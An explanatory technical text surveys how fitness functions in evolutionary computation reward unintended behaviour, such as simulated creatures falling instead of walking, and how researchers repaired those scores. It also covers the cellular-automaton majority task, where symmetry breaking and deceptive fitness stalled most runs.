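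One of Faldor and Cully's scores rewards patterns that keep the same appearance. A neural network condenses each frame into eight numbers, and the score falls as those numbers move away from their average. The program first crops the frame around the pattern's centre of mass, so travelling does not lower the score. Faldor and Cully acknowledge that the score tends to penalise patterns that are stable but periodic. The Game of Life's glider cycles through four shapes, so the score would put it at a disadvantage, much as Lentz and Espeleta's bonus for changing size did.

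Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, argue that rewarding only stability doesn't encourage exploration, while rewarding only exploration would fill the population with patterns that explode or dissipate. They combined stability with two measures of novelty. Variety in the final populations was 0.9% higher than with stability alone. This small gain is inconclusive because both versions used a search method that preserves variety by itself.

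It is also possible to write down exactly what a glider is and score that. Kojima, Yevenko and Ikegami (2025), in *The Glider Equation for Asymptotic Lenia*, worked with a version of Lenia that obeys a differential equation. Let u be the pattern and v its velocity. If the pattern moves without changing shape, then at every point

u − v · ∇u − T(K ∗ u) = 0,

where K ∗ u is the weighted average over the neighbourhood, T is the bell-shaped function that sets the value each cell tends towards, and ∇u is the slope of the pattern. Squaring the left-hand side and adding it up over the grid gives an error that is zero only for an exact solution. Kojima and colleagues reduced this error by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pattern in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

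Starting from a smooth blob, the method recovered a known glider. With the target speed fixed at 3.4 pixels per unit of time, close to the glider's own speed, the error stuck at about 0.1 because the slight mismatch ruled out an exact solution. When the method could also adjust the speed, the error fell to about 0.00001.

But many of the patterns that satisfied the equation later fell apart. The equation requires a pattern to move without changing shape, but does not require it to recover from a small disturbance. A pencil balanced on its point similarly satisfies the equations for standing still, yet falls when nudged. When Kojima and colleagues asked for a speed of 6.0 and allowed the rule to change too, they got patterns that came close to that speed but eventually dissipated. When they asked for a speed of zero, some patterns lost their symmetry and glided away. An empty grid also satisfies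 the equation at any speed, and they started from a blob partly to steer the search towards compact patterns. The equation exactly describes one property of a lasting glider, but survival has to be checked separately.

### Counting cells on every tenth frame

*Capturing Emerging Complexity in Lenia* (Jain, Shrestha and Nichele, 2023) also uses sampling at intervals, which caused the trouble in the worked example. Its target is complex behaviour, not specifically travel. The fitness is the standard deviation, across frames, of the number of cells above a threshold. This rewards patterns whose number of live cells keeps changing, so a glider of constant size scores 0 however far it travels.

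Each run lasted 100 frames. The researchers compared scoring all the frames, every tenth frame, or only the last ten. They wanted the score to reflect behaviour that persisted, not just the first changes after a random start. Scoring every tenth frame gave the best results both for the plain cell count, with a fitness of about 436, and for a count of cells in frames that a neural network had compressed and then reconstructed, with a fitness of about 500.

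These are values of the score itself, and the three choices of frames measure slightly different things. The last ten frames leave out the period when a random board settles down, so their counts should vary less even if the behaviour is identical. A higher score for every tenth frame is therefore weak evidence that this choice captures complexity better.

Jain and colleagues report no distortion from the sampling. In principle, the timing effect from the worked example applies, and a board whose live-cell count rises and falls every 20 frames could score far more than one whose count does so every ten. Their comparison could not have revealed this, because each way of choosing frames guided a separate set of runs. A direct test would be to score the same finished runs again with every record taken five frames later. A pattern that scored well because of this timing would then lose most of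 its score.

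## Simulated creatures that fall over instead of walking or jumping

Creatures in a physics simulator have weight, unlike patterns in the Game of Life and Lenia, so a tall creature can pick up speed by falling over. People trying to evolve creatures that walk or jump have repeatedly first got ones that fall over.

### Karl Sims's block creatures

Karl Sims's 1994 creatures had bodies made of rectangular blocks connected by joints. A compact set of instructions specified each creature's body and controller, and could reuse the same description, such as that of a leg, several times. In the controller, sensors measured joint angles and contact with the ground, a network of simple units added, compared or generated signals, and the outputs became forces at the joints. Body and controller evolved together, usually in a population of 300. The best fifth survived each generation, and their offspring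 filled the remaining places. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and each test took about ten seconds of simulated time.

Sims first tried to evolve walking creatures by rewarding average speed over the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that he hoped for limbs or snakelike motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some went on to somersault, which carried them further.

Evolutionary search finds falling easily because each small increase in height raises the score. Like the toppling pole in the worked example, a falling body gains half its height in distance, so a 2-metre pole averages 0.1 metres per second over a ten-second test and a 3-metre pole averages 0.15. A gait, by contrast, raises the score only once body and controller work together. A creature that walks at half a metre per second still beats any pole shorter than 10 metres, so falling is a local optimum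 rather than the global one unless bodies can grow that tall.

### Sims's repairs

Sims dealt with falling by letting each body settle before the test began. The program switched off friction and all joint forces and ran the simulation until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. A body in an unstable stance had fallen by then, so the fall did not count towards its score. A tower on a broad base could still stay upright through the settling period and push itself over afterwards, but none of the walkers Sims describes did so. They shuffled, hopped, crawled on leg-like limbs or moved like inchworms. A few wagged an appendage in the air, which rocked the body back and forth and moved it forward.

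Falling over became a problem again when Sims made creatures compete for control of a cube. Very tall creatures toppled onto it before their opponents could reach it, so he started taller creatures further from the cube.

Sims also scored swimmers by their greatest distance from the starting point, so that they couldn't score well by swimming in circles. A creature swimming in a circle with a radius of 1 metre never gets more than 2 metres away, however fast it goes. Under this rule, the rocker in the worked example would earn 6 points for the whole run instead of 60, and the walker would still earn 20.

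The other fix gave more weight to speed near the end of the test, so that a creature could not score well with a single push at the start. For example, a creature that pushes off at 4 metres per second and then coasts, losing 39% of its speed every second, is slower after five seconds than one that paddles steadily at 0.5 metres per second.

| Creature | Metres in first 5 seconds | Metres in last 5 seconds | Total |
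|---|---|---|---|
| Single push | 7.3 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Steady paddling | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The creature that makes a single push scores higher than the paddler on total distance, but the paddler scores higher if the last five seconds count at least 2.6 times as much as the first five.

That corrects the ranking, but it doesn't help a population that has no paddlers yet. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, ran into this problem when they rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and 2000. Most creatures in the first generations hardly moved, so a creature that pushed off just once scored far above the rest under either weighting. Late weighting helped somewhat, but populations still often got stuck on one-push swimmers, and no easy series of mutations led from there to repeated strokes.

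Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without them travelling anywhere. Taylor and Massey experimented with scoring the movement of the body part that had moved least, instead of the centre of mass. This also deals with the row of cells that grows only at the front. They also tried tests of up to 50 seconds, but however long a test lasted, they could not be sure that a creature would keep moving after it ended.

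They thought a careful enough score could probably exclude every unwanted behaviour, but they had wanted to name a goal and let evolution work out the details. Simple scores sometimes succeeded. Their runs produced swimmers that moved like snakes, corkscrewed through the water or pushed against it with appendages.

### Scores for jumping

Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe two scores he used to select them. The first was the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a jumper raises it to about 14.5 cm, while a motionless 30 cm tower scores 15 cm.

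Krcah then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower scores nothing under this rule, but some creatures in the new runs were extremely tall and scored almost ten times better than before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot, which had been the lowest block, swung up into the air.

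Sims had scored jumping slightly differently, by the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. If the program identifies the lowest part again at each moment, the upside-down pole gains almost nothing, because its head is near the ground. The table compares the three scores in centimetres, using illustrative sizes for the tower and the pole.

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest point of the block that started lowest | Highest point of whichever part is lowest at the time |
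|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm jumper that rises 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless 40 cm tower | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 cm pole that turns upside down | 40 or more | up to 80 | close to 0 |

The jumper ranks first only in the last column, which measures jumping in the ordinary sense of the whole body leaving the ground.

A well-chosen score doesn't protect against a faulty simulator. In Sims's jumping runs, creatures that knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way set off a collision error that threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues also describe soft robots from Nick Cheney and colleagues that shrank to a few cells. The simulator took longer time steps for small bodies, so the bottom cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, which made the robots vibrate their way along. In both cases the score measured what it was meant to, and the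 researchers repaired the simulator.

In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami rewarded creatures for how far they threw a block. One creature stood on the block, flung itself into a somersault and let go when the block was at its highest point. The rotation became forward speed, as it does when footballers somersault into a throw-in. This somersault did serve the goal, because the task was to throw the block and the score measured how far it went.

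### Kesteloot's springs and muscles

Lawrence Kesteloot's *Genetic Robots* (2006) is a first-hand account of one long series of repairs. The robots were masses connected by springs in a two-dimensional room, modelled on the online game Soda Constructor. Some springs were muscles, which contracted at regular intervals. Kesteloot wanted several muscles to work together to pull the robot along the ground.

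| Score or change | What evolved |
|---|---|
| How well the robot got from one side of the room to the other | A tall stick that fell over |
| How quickly it touched one wall and then the other | A very wide robot that collapsed, touching the right wall and then the left |
| Distance in a fixed time, with no walls | A pogo stick |
| The same, with different gravity in each generation | Still a pogo stick |
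| The same, after a bug fix | A leaning triangle |
| Walls again, with a touch reversing the muscles' timing | An unstable pogo stick that started on the right and ended flat on the left |
| Early movement gradually left out of the score | A walker |

The second score was meant to rule out falling, but it only rewarded width instead of height. Varying the gravity was a more general idea. A pogo stick's bounce has to match the gravity, so Kesteloot expected the changes to disrupt it. They didn't, because a bug made the stick's heavy top fall too slowly. Kesteloot noticed the bug only because one robot spun as it fell. After the bug was fixed, the stable pogo stick never reappeared.

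The triangle moved well enough but could not have stopped or turned round, which the score did not require. Kesteloot put the walls back to get a robot that could reverse, but the search again produced robots that fell over.

For the last change, Kesteloot counted the whole distance in the first few generations, then gradually excluded more of the early movement, up to the first half of the test. The pogo stick spent the second half lying on the ground, so its advantage shrank and other designs could develop. The gradual schedule may have mattered because, if no early robot could keep moving for long, counting only the second half from the start would have given them all about the same score.

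Kesteloot thinks that simple, quick solutions make it very hard for more interesting but initially slow machines to compete. On this view, each new rule against a particular trick left fast starters with their advantage. Kesteloot suspects that ignoring the opening seconds from the beginning might have produced interesting machines straight away. He also suggested, but did not try, scoring only a tenth of each test and choosing a different tenth every generation. A stick that falls within the first second of a ten-second test would then score in about one generation in ten, while a walker would score in all of them.

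Kesteloot's evidence for the last repair is one series of attempts, and the article doesn't say how many runs it included. By then Kesteloot had also fixed the bug and changed how the muscles responded to walls, and either change could have contributed to the result. Seven years after the original project, Kesteloot could not get the program to evolve the first two robots again, so they were rebuilt by hand for the article.

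### Designs that start slowly

Designs that score low at first can lose even when no competitor is exploiting the fitness function. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, studied soft robots built on a three-by-three grid, where each cell could be empty, soft, rigid or one of two kinds of muscle. They trained a controller for every workable body, 1,305,840 in all, to estimate how well each could travel over flat ground. They then ran three evolutionary methods that change body and controller together, 100 times each, and compared the results with these estimates.

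The three methods found a near-optimal body in only 17, 22 and 13 runs out of 100. In 78, 38 and 57 runs, the search ended on a body that could have been improved by changing a single cell. This happened because a new body inherits a controller tuned to the old one. It does badly at first, and selection removes it before its own controller has time to develop. When Mertan and Cheney searched over bodies alone and scored each by its performance after training, they consistently found near-optimal bodies with less computation.

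They compare the effect to a first-mover advantage in business, where customers stay with an established product because switching is costly. It resembles Kesteloot's explanation, except that the early leaders here really did travel and had well-optimised controllers. Reducing selection against new bodies did not reliably solve the problem. The method that did this was the one with 13 successes, although it also found the best robot.

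Changing the body during evolution sometimes helped. For two of the five best bodies, a controller trained only on the finished body was unlikely to match the one that had evolved through a series of earlier bodies, which may have been stepping stones. Mertan and Cheney concede that the comparison isn't quite fair, since they picked these successes from 300 runs and gave each of those runs twice as much computation.

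Time-saving rules can further disadvantage creatures that start slowly. Taylor and Massey stopped a test halfway through if the creature had covered less than a fifth of the distance that the previous generation's weakest survivor covered in its full test. If that survivor had been the one-push swimmer in the example, which covers 7.9 metres, they would have stopped the test of any paddler slower than about 0.32 metres per second.

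Another shortcut is to test a body without training a controller for it. *Panini* (2026) scores robot bodies by how far their centre of mass moves under one fixed, wave-like gait, assuming that bodies that do well in this test will also do well with a trained controller. Across 31 bodies, the rank correlation between untrained and trained performance was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This just missed conventional statistical significance, and *Panini* concludes that the proxy is too weak to rank bodies on its own.

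### Holding the walker up

A designer can also change the body instead of the score. Wolff, Pettersson and colleagues evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot in *Structural Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking in 3D Simulation*. They note that scoring only distance often produces a robot that throws itself forward, and that the search then stalls almost immediately. This happens because falling is much easier to find than walking, even though walking would score higher.

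Adding terms for posture to a fitness function often leads to unnatural gaits. *Emergent Morphology*, which describes Ventrella's evolved stick figures, gives an example. A reward for holding the head high produced upright bodies, some of them almost human, but they propped themselves up on a large tail like a kangaroo's. The figures had no sense of balance, so a third support was probably the easiest way to keep the head up.

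Wolff and colleagues attached a weightless frame that kept their robot from falling, but the evolved gaits came to rely on it. When the frame had four contact points, the search produced hopping, unnaturally long steps, and a run that could not stay balanced once the frame was removed. Gradually raising the frame did not help, and neither did lowering the fitness score each time the frame touched the ground. With two contact points, the robot used its torso as a third leg. After the researchers prevented that, the long steps returned.

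The steps did come down to a normal length under one rule, which removed the frame for the rest of the test if the robot's hips dropped below a set height. After further evolution of the robot's feedback and sideways balance, the best robot could generally walk without the frame for as long as the simulation ran.

A simpler arrangement also worked. The frame was present for only the first second, so a robot that leaned on it soon fell, while one that could keep walking once started kept adding to its distance. Evolving the gait in two stages, with some joints locked at first, produced a slow, stable walk of 0.58 metres per second. A single stage produced 0.90 metres per second, but the gait looked rather unstable. Wolff and colleagues helped the robot at the start of the test, whereas Sims and Kesteloot had withheld points for that period.

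### Two changes to a humanoid's score

Jackson and Channon, in *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, compared fitness functions under controlled conditions, with 20 runs of each. They used a standard simulated humanoid and an evolution strategy, a method that tries many random variations of one controller and shifts it towards those that score well. The fitness function added up the following over all time steps:

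score per step = speed − energy cost − impact cost + bonus for not having failed.

A test lasted up to 1,000 steps and ended early if the torso went above or below a set range of heights, so falling earned little. Jackson and Channon say that the impact cost prevented hopping. But many of the evolved humanoids travelled slowly by shuffling, sliding along the floor with small movements of their feet.

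The first change cut the energy cost to a quarter from step 500 onwards. Jackson and Channon delayed the cut because a humanoid needs time to get from its starting pose into a steady rhythm, and they thought a lower energy cost at the start could disrupt this. The second change ended the test when the humanoid was badly off balance. The humanoid failed if its torso's centre of mass moved outside a circle on the ground, centred midway between its feet, with a radius of 0.75 times the distance from that midpoint to either foot.

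Each change more than doubled both the median speed and the median distance. These are nearly the same result, because the median test lasted the full 1,000 steps with or without the changes. A balance circle with a radius of 0.5 also doubled the medians, but a radius of 0.25 was so strict that no successful gait evolved.

Using both changes together gave little further improvement under normal conditions. Jackson and Channon suggest that the two may counteract each other, since one allows more movement and the other restricts it. But the combination was clearly better when they added random noise to the humanoid's actions. At an intermediate noise level, its median speed and distance were more than double those achieved with the original score or either change alone.

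The experiment is better evidence than the anecdotes because the researchers reported every run, including the unsuccessful ones. The exact size of the gains is less certain, since each version had only 20 runs and the researchers tried several settings of each change. The gaits also remained odd, since the score rewarded speed and balance, neither of which requires walking like a person. With the energy change, the best humanoids put one leg in front of the other, but with the balance rule, one dragged itself along on one leg while pumping an arm.

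Jackson and Channon also cite an earlier experiment in which a special-case bonus worked. Reil and Husbands evolved two-legged walkers using distance from the starting point as the score. Stable walking emerged in 10% of their attempts, and in 80% when they added a bonus for oscillation. A creature could earn this bonus just by rocking, but walking also requires oscillation, so a walker earns both the bonus and the points for distance. In the worked example, by contrast, rocking and travelling competed for points.

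### Ending the test at a fall

Many walking tasks now include a rule like the humanoid's height limit, which ends the test when the torso drops too low. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, explain that this saves computation and makes learning easier. Suppose a robot walks well for ten seconds, falls, and then thrashes on the ground. Without the cutoff, the energy penalties for thrashing count against the good steps before the fall.

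They also describe what happened when Batra and colleagues removed the cutoff for a simulated humanoid. The researchers were searching for a variety of gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed that a gait in which the feet never touch the ground was impossible. The humanoid fell over at once but, unlike Sims's falling creatures, kept travelling. It pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the floor.

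The cutoff can also affect which body a designer would choose. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) trained controllers for 100 robot bodies from earlier evolutionary experiments, with a reward of forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. Strict cutoffs kept training close to standing positions, while training without them also exposed the robots to positions after a fall. If every test ends at a fall, it cannot measure how well a body recovers. Which bodies looked best depended on the kind of training.

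Some recent systems generate the safeguards automatically. *Habitats* (2026) evolves reward programs for simulated agents, and one program made a cheetah-like body jump. It rewarded upward speed and height above the normal standing position, and penalised sideways travel, tilting and spinning. Those penalties would count heavily against Krcah's somersaulting pole, but they would also count against the somersaulting catapult, even though spinning was a good way for it to throw.

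## Cellular automata evolved to find the majority

The creatures fell over because the score rewarded falling. In a series of experiments with cellular automata in the 1990s, the score was just the share of correct answers, but most runs still stalled on a poor method.

Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1994), in *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, worked with a ring of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of the three cells on each side. The whole ring should settle on whichever value most cells held at the start. A tie is impossible because 149 is odd.

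### Why the task is hard for local rules

An ordinary program would count the 1s, but each cell in the ring has access to only seven of the 149 cells and stores nothing but its own value. In *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield tested a rule that sets each cell to the majority value of those seven. It got none of 10,000 random starting patterns right. Under this rule, the border between a run of 1s and a run of 0s never moves. The last 1 has four 1s (itself and three neighbours) and three 0s in its neighbourhood, so it stays a 1, and the first 0 stays a 0 for the same reason.

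The benchmark is a rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand, usually called the GKL rule. They wanted a way to store a single bit reliably in a noisy system, and the rule turned out to be good at finding majorities too:

- A cell holding 0 takes the majority value among itself, the cell one place to its left and the cell three places to its left.
- A cell holding 1 does the same with the cells one and three places to its right.

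Suppose the ring starts with a solid block of 60 0s and another of 89 1s. Reading from left to right, the border from 0s to 1s stays put. At the other border, the neighbouring 1 and 0 swap values, and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s spreads from there by one cell per step in each direction. After 60 steps it has replaced all the 0s. The remaining 1s then advance into the checkerboard from the border that had stayed put, at three cells per step, and fill the ring about 60 steps later. The shorter block always disappears first, so the ring ends up filled with the majority value, although no single cell has access to the length of either block.

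Most starting patterns are more irregular, so the rule has to compare many small regions and then larger ones. Nearly all its mistakes occur when the numbers of 0s and 1s are close. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, cites proofs that no single rule of this kind can be right every time on rings of every size.

### The search and its score

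Seven cells can hold 2⁷ = 128 combinations of 0s and 1s. A rule is therefore a string of 128 outputs, one for each combination, listed in order from 0000000 to 1111111. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, far too many to try.

The genetic algorithm kept a population of 100 rules. In each generation it copied the best 20 unchanged and replaced the other 80 with offspring, made by crossing pairs of the best 20 and then flipping two outputs in each child. The fitness function was

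score = (starting patterns classified correctly) / 100,

with 100 fresh patterns in every generation. A ring that ended with 148 correct cells and one wrong one earned nothing.

The choice of starting patterns made the task easier, though. If a coin flip sets each cell, about 99% of patterns have between 40% and 60% 1s, and in 13% the majority leads by a single cell. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1997), in an overview also called *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, report that the search rarely got started on such patterns. The researchers therefore spread the share of 1s evenly between 0% and 100%, with exactly half the patterns on each side of 50%. The easier patterns worked like partial credit, although partly correct answers earned no points.

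*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which had a loophole similar to the one in the rocker example. When every run stopped after the same number of steps, some rules made the whole ring flip between all 0s and all 1s and happened to show the right answer when they were scored. Varying the length of the runs removed this advantage. The group later made flipping in unison a separate task and evolved rules that did it from a random start.

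### Four epochs of innovation

The best score in a run usually rose in jumps separated by level stretches. Mitchell and colleagues divided this history into four "epochs of innovation", each beginning with a new strategy.

In the first epoch, the best rules always give the same answer. A rule whose outputs are all 0 turns any ring to 0s in one step. Exactly half the test patterns have a majority of 0s, so the rule scores 0.5 without using any information about the pattern. This beats most random rules, which never settle on all 0s or all 1s and get almost every pattern wrong. The first population always included rules with nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s as outputs, because the researchers had spread it evenly over the possible proportions of 1s.

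Rules in the second epoch still give one answer nearly every time but make an exception for extreme patterns. A rule that normally turns the ring to 0s turns it to 1s if almost every cell starts as a 1. It does this by outputting 1 for the eight combinations with six or seven 1s. Crossover finds such rules easily because six of those eight combinations are among the last 17 in the rule table. A child that takes its first 111 outputs from a mostly-0 parent and its last 17 from a mostly-1 parent has most of the outputs it needs. Without crossover, the second epoch began much later on average. In a run that Das and colleagues followed closely, the first rule of this type scored 0.61.

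In the third epoch, the rule's answer starts to depend on evidence of which state is in the majority. The rule turns the ring to 0s unless the ring contains a long enough block of 1s, typically around seven cells, which then grows until it fills the ring. (In about half the runs, the roles of 0 and 1 are reversed.) This strategy works because long blocks of 1s are much more common when there are more 1s. On a ring of 149 cells, a block of at least seven 1s appears in about 81% of random patterns with 60% 1s but in only 14% of those with 40%. The run that Das and colleagues followed reached this strategy in generation 13, with a score of 0.82.

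Early versions grow blocks that are too short, grow them too slowly, or create new blocks by accident. Selection corrects many of these errors. The fourth epoch begins when the corrections stop, with scores of about 0.9 or higher. Most runs did not improve after that.

These high scores depend on the easy test patterns. The table gives the share of correct answers on 10,000 patterns made by coin flips, for rings of three sizes. Crutchfield and colleagues measured the majority vote and the evolved rules, and Das and colleagues measured the GKL rule.

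| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among seven cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same answer | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Evolved, grows blocks of seven or more 1s | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Best evolved rule, uses checkerboard signals | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| GKL rule, designed by hand | 0.816 | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The block-growing rule gets worse on larger rings because long blocks become common regardless of which state is in the majority. A coin-flip pattern contains a block of at least seven 1s about 44% of the time on 149 cells, 90% on 599 and 98% on 999. On the largest ring, the rule therefore outputs "1" almost every time, as some of its ancestors did in the first epoch.

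### How favouring one answer blocks the way

The task is symmetric between 0 and 1, so swapping them throughout the starting pattern reverses the correct answer. A rule that grows blocks of 1s but not blocks of 0s lacks this symmetry, as do the simpler rules that came before it. Mitchell and colleagues call this loss "symmetry breaking" and consider it the main reason the search stalled.

The rule table shows why favouring one side is much easier. A rule that treats 0 and 1 alike must give opposite outputs for opposite combinations, such as 0000111 and 1111000. Suppose such a rule is applied to a long, solid block of 1s surrounded by 0s. Six combinations occur across the left end of the block, from 0000001 to 0111111, and six across the right end, from 1111110 to 1000000. Each combination on the left has its opposite on the right, so exactly one of each pair outputs a 1. These twelve cells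 therefore contain six 1s, the same number as before the step, so the block cannot have grown if the rule leaves solid regions alone.

The GKL rule gives opposite outputs for two combinations when one is the mirror image of the other with 0s and 1s swapped, and the same count applies to it. It relies on the checkerboard to determine which side is larger, and the checkerboard depends on many outputs in combination. A rule that favours 1s doesn't need the checkerboard. It can output 1 for both 0000111 and 1110000, where a 0 has three 1s beside it, and the block of 1s then grows by one cell at each end.

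Further improvements make the rule treat 0s and 1s less evenly. A rule that grows blocks of 1s makes fewer mistakes if it clears away stray 1s quickly, which means changing more of its other outputs to 0. In the 1993 experiment, the final rules clustered around 55 or 73 outputs of 1, depending on which side the run had favoured. The GKL rule has 64, half of the total. A rule with 55 would have to change at least nine outputs from 0 to 1 to match it, and many of those changes, made on their own, would create false blocks that fill the ring.

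When Mitchell and colleagues picked parents at random instead of by score, the population drifted towards the middle value, 64, and stayed there. Selection, not chance, had therefore moved the population to one side when parents were picked by score.

The search stalled mainly because of a local optimum. The GKL rule, a handmade example of the goal, scored about 0.98 on the evenly spread patterns, while no rule in the 1993 experiment scored above 0.95. The better strategy scored higher, so the optimum was not misplaced, but no easy series of improvements led there from the block-growing rules.

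Scores also plateau somewhat near the top. A difference of 0.03 is three patterns in 100, and a single rule's score varies by about 0.02 from one sample to the next. Mitchell and colleagues started a search with rules that each differed from the GKL rule in a single output. The search failed to find and keep the GKL rule because its score was not reliably higher than those of its slightly worse neighbours.

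Partial credit made little difference in the 1993 experiment. In 30 runs, each rule was scored by the share of cells that ended with the correct value, while another 30 runs gave credit only when every cell in the ring was correct. Both sets of runs produced block-growing rules, and the best rule in each scored about 0.95.

### The few runs that found signals

Crutchfield and colleagues sorted 300 runs by their final strategy. In 11, the best rules still gave one answer nearly every time, and in 280 they grew blocks. In the other nine, they used moving signals much like those of the GKL rule. (Das and colleagues had earlier counted seven such runs.)

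Crutchfield and colleagues traced the ancestors of one of these signalling rules:

| Generation | Strategy | Score in the search | Score on coin-flip patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Always 1s | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 1s, unless there are very few 1s at the start | 0.61 | 0.500 |
| 13 | 1s, unless there is a long enough block of 0s | 0.82 | 0.513 |
| 17 | Mostly checkerboard signals, sometimes block growth | 0.92 | 0.595 |
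| 18 | The same, with signals that no longer favour 1s | 0.98 | 0.691 |
| 33 | Checkerboard signals without block growth | 0.97 | 0.735 |

The checkerboard appeared in generation 8, when it did nothing useful. Crutchfield and colleagues altered the rule so that the pattern could not spread, and the rule's score stayed the same. By generation 17 the checkerboard was useful, and blocking it cut the score in the search from 0.92 to 0.86 and the score on coin-flip patterns from 0.595 to 0.54. The fitness function had never rewarded the checkerboard as a step towards anything, so its presence when it became useful was partly luck.

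This run is also an exception to the explanation that symmetry breaking stops the search. Its rule in generation 13 favoured one side as clearly as those in the runs that stalled, but the run later reached a more symmetrical strategy. In 1994, Mitchell and colleagues considered whether lopsided rules might lead to symmetrical ones, and wrote that this had not happened in their experiments. It evidently can happen, but signalling strategies emerged in only about 3% of runs, and most of the others stopped at the same intermediate behaviour.

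After generation 18, the score in the search had almost no room to rise, but the score on coin-flip patterns kept improving and reached 0.775 in generation 64.

### Harder tests and shared credit

The evenly spread patterns helped the search at the start but hindered it later. Any rule that grows blocks correctly classifies nearly all the patterns on its favoured side and the extreme ones on the other side, so fewer than half of the tests distinguish between such rules. Using coin-flip patterns from the beginning would bring back the original problem.

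Mitchell and colleagues proposed coevolving the rules with a second population of starting patterns. A pattern scores well if the current rules misclassify it, so the patterns should become harder as the rules improve. The group was still exploring the idea in the 1997 overview.

Taken literally, the idea has a weakness, because even good rules do little better than guessing on the hardest patterns, those with 75 cells of one kind and 74 of the other. If such patterns take over, the scores are again little help in telling which rules are better. Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack dealt with this in 1998 by rewarding patterns only where some rules could do better than chance, and their best rules outperformed the GKL rule. Crutchfield and colleagues put the best known score for a seven-cell neighbourhood at about 0.85 on coin-flip patterns, which they think is close to the limit.

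Sharing credit is another way to favour rules that solve hard patterns. Each pattern is worth one point, split equally among the rules that classify it correctly. Suppose 99 rules always answer "0" and one always answers "1", and there are 50 test patterns of each kind. Under the ordinary score, each rule gets 50 points. With sharing, each of the 99 gets about half a point and the rule that answers "1" gets 50. Neither answer can easily take over the population, so sharing directly counters early symmetry breaking.

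Justin Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield compared the two methods in 2000 and concluded that the improvements from using both together came largely from sharing credit. This suggests that harder tests mattered less than preserving rules that could solve cases most other rules could not.

In 20 of the 1993 runs, Mitchell and colleagues tried to keep the rules varied by rejecting any new rule that differed from the best rules by fewer than 38 outputs on average, but the results hardly changed. Two rules can differ in 38 outputs and still both grow blocks of 1s. Sharing credit instead rewards rules for getting different patterns right.

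Another option is to penalise lopsided rules or allow only symmetrical ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggested both but warned that the restriction might make new strategies harder to find. The traced run gives some support to that concern, since a ban on lopsided rules would have excluded the ancestral rules in that run.

The task is much easier if the ring doesn't have to end up all 0s or all 1s. Crutchfield and colleagues describe work by Capcarrere and others on a rule that updates each cell using only its own state and those of its two nearest neighbours. Each 1 moves right if the next cell is 0, like a car on a one-lane road. On a ring of 149 cells, after at most 75 steps, 0s and 1s alternate except in runs of the majority value, so any two equal neighbours show which value is in the majority. This rule is always right, but it never turns the whole ring to 0s or 1s, so it would score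 close to zero under the original fitness function.

### How far the result generalises

Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that genetic algorithms in general, and even natural evolution, tend to break symmetries for short-term gain. Their evidence comes from one task whose symmetry is unusually obvious. They recommend that anyone using a genetic algorithm first work out which symmetries a good solution should have.

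They also list seven other obstacles, including noisy scores, the fixed size of the ring and the loss of variety, and say that none of the eight is specific to this task. Most of them help the search early on. For example, the order of the outputs lets crossover reach the second epoch quickly, but it scatters the outputs that a checkerboard signal needs, so crossover can rarely pass them on together.

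*Symmetry Breaking in Population-Based Optimization* makes a related argument about a large class of hard problems, using as examples a simple neural network and K-SAT, the problem of satisfying many logical conditions at once. Good solutions to these problems lie in widely separated regions, and a population of limited size soon gathers in one of them. The paper argues that the success of an evolutionary search depends strongly on how this happens. This supports the idea that early commitment matters well beyond cellular automata, although a population can also gather in one region without favouring one answer over another.

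## Robots in a maze scored by distance to the exit

In the majority task, selection for higher scores pushed most rules away from the balanced design that scores best. A fitness function is deceptive when its improvements lead the search away from the goal in this way. David Goldberg introduced the idea in 1987, and the usual small example is a trap function. Lobo, in *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms*, gives one for strings of four bits, where 1111 scores 4 and 0000 scores 3. Only the number of ones matters, and in the standard version the scores are:

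| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

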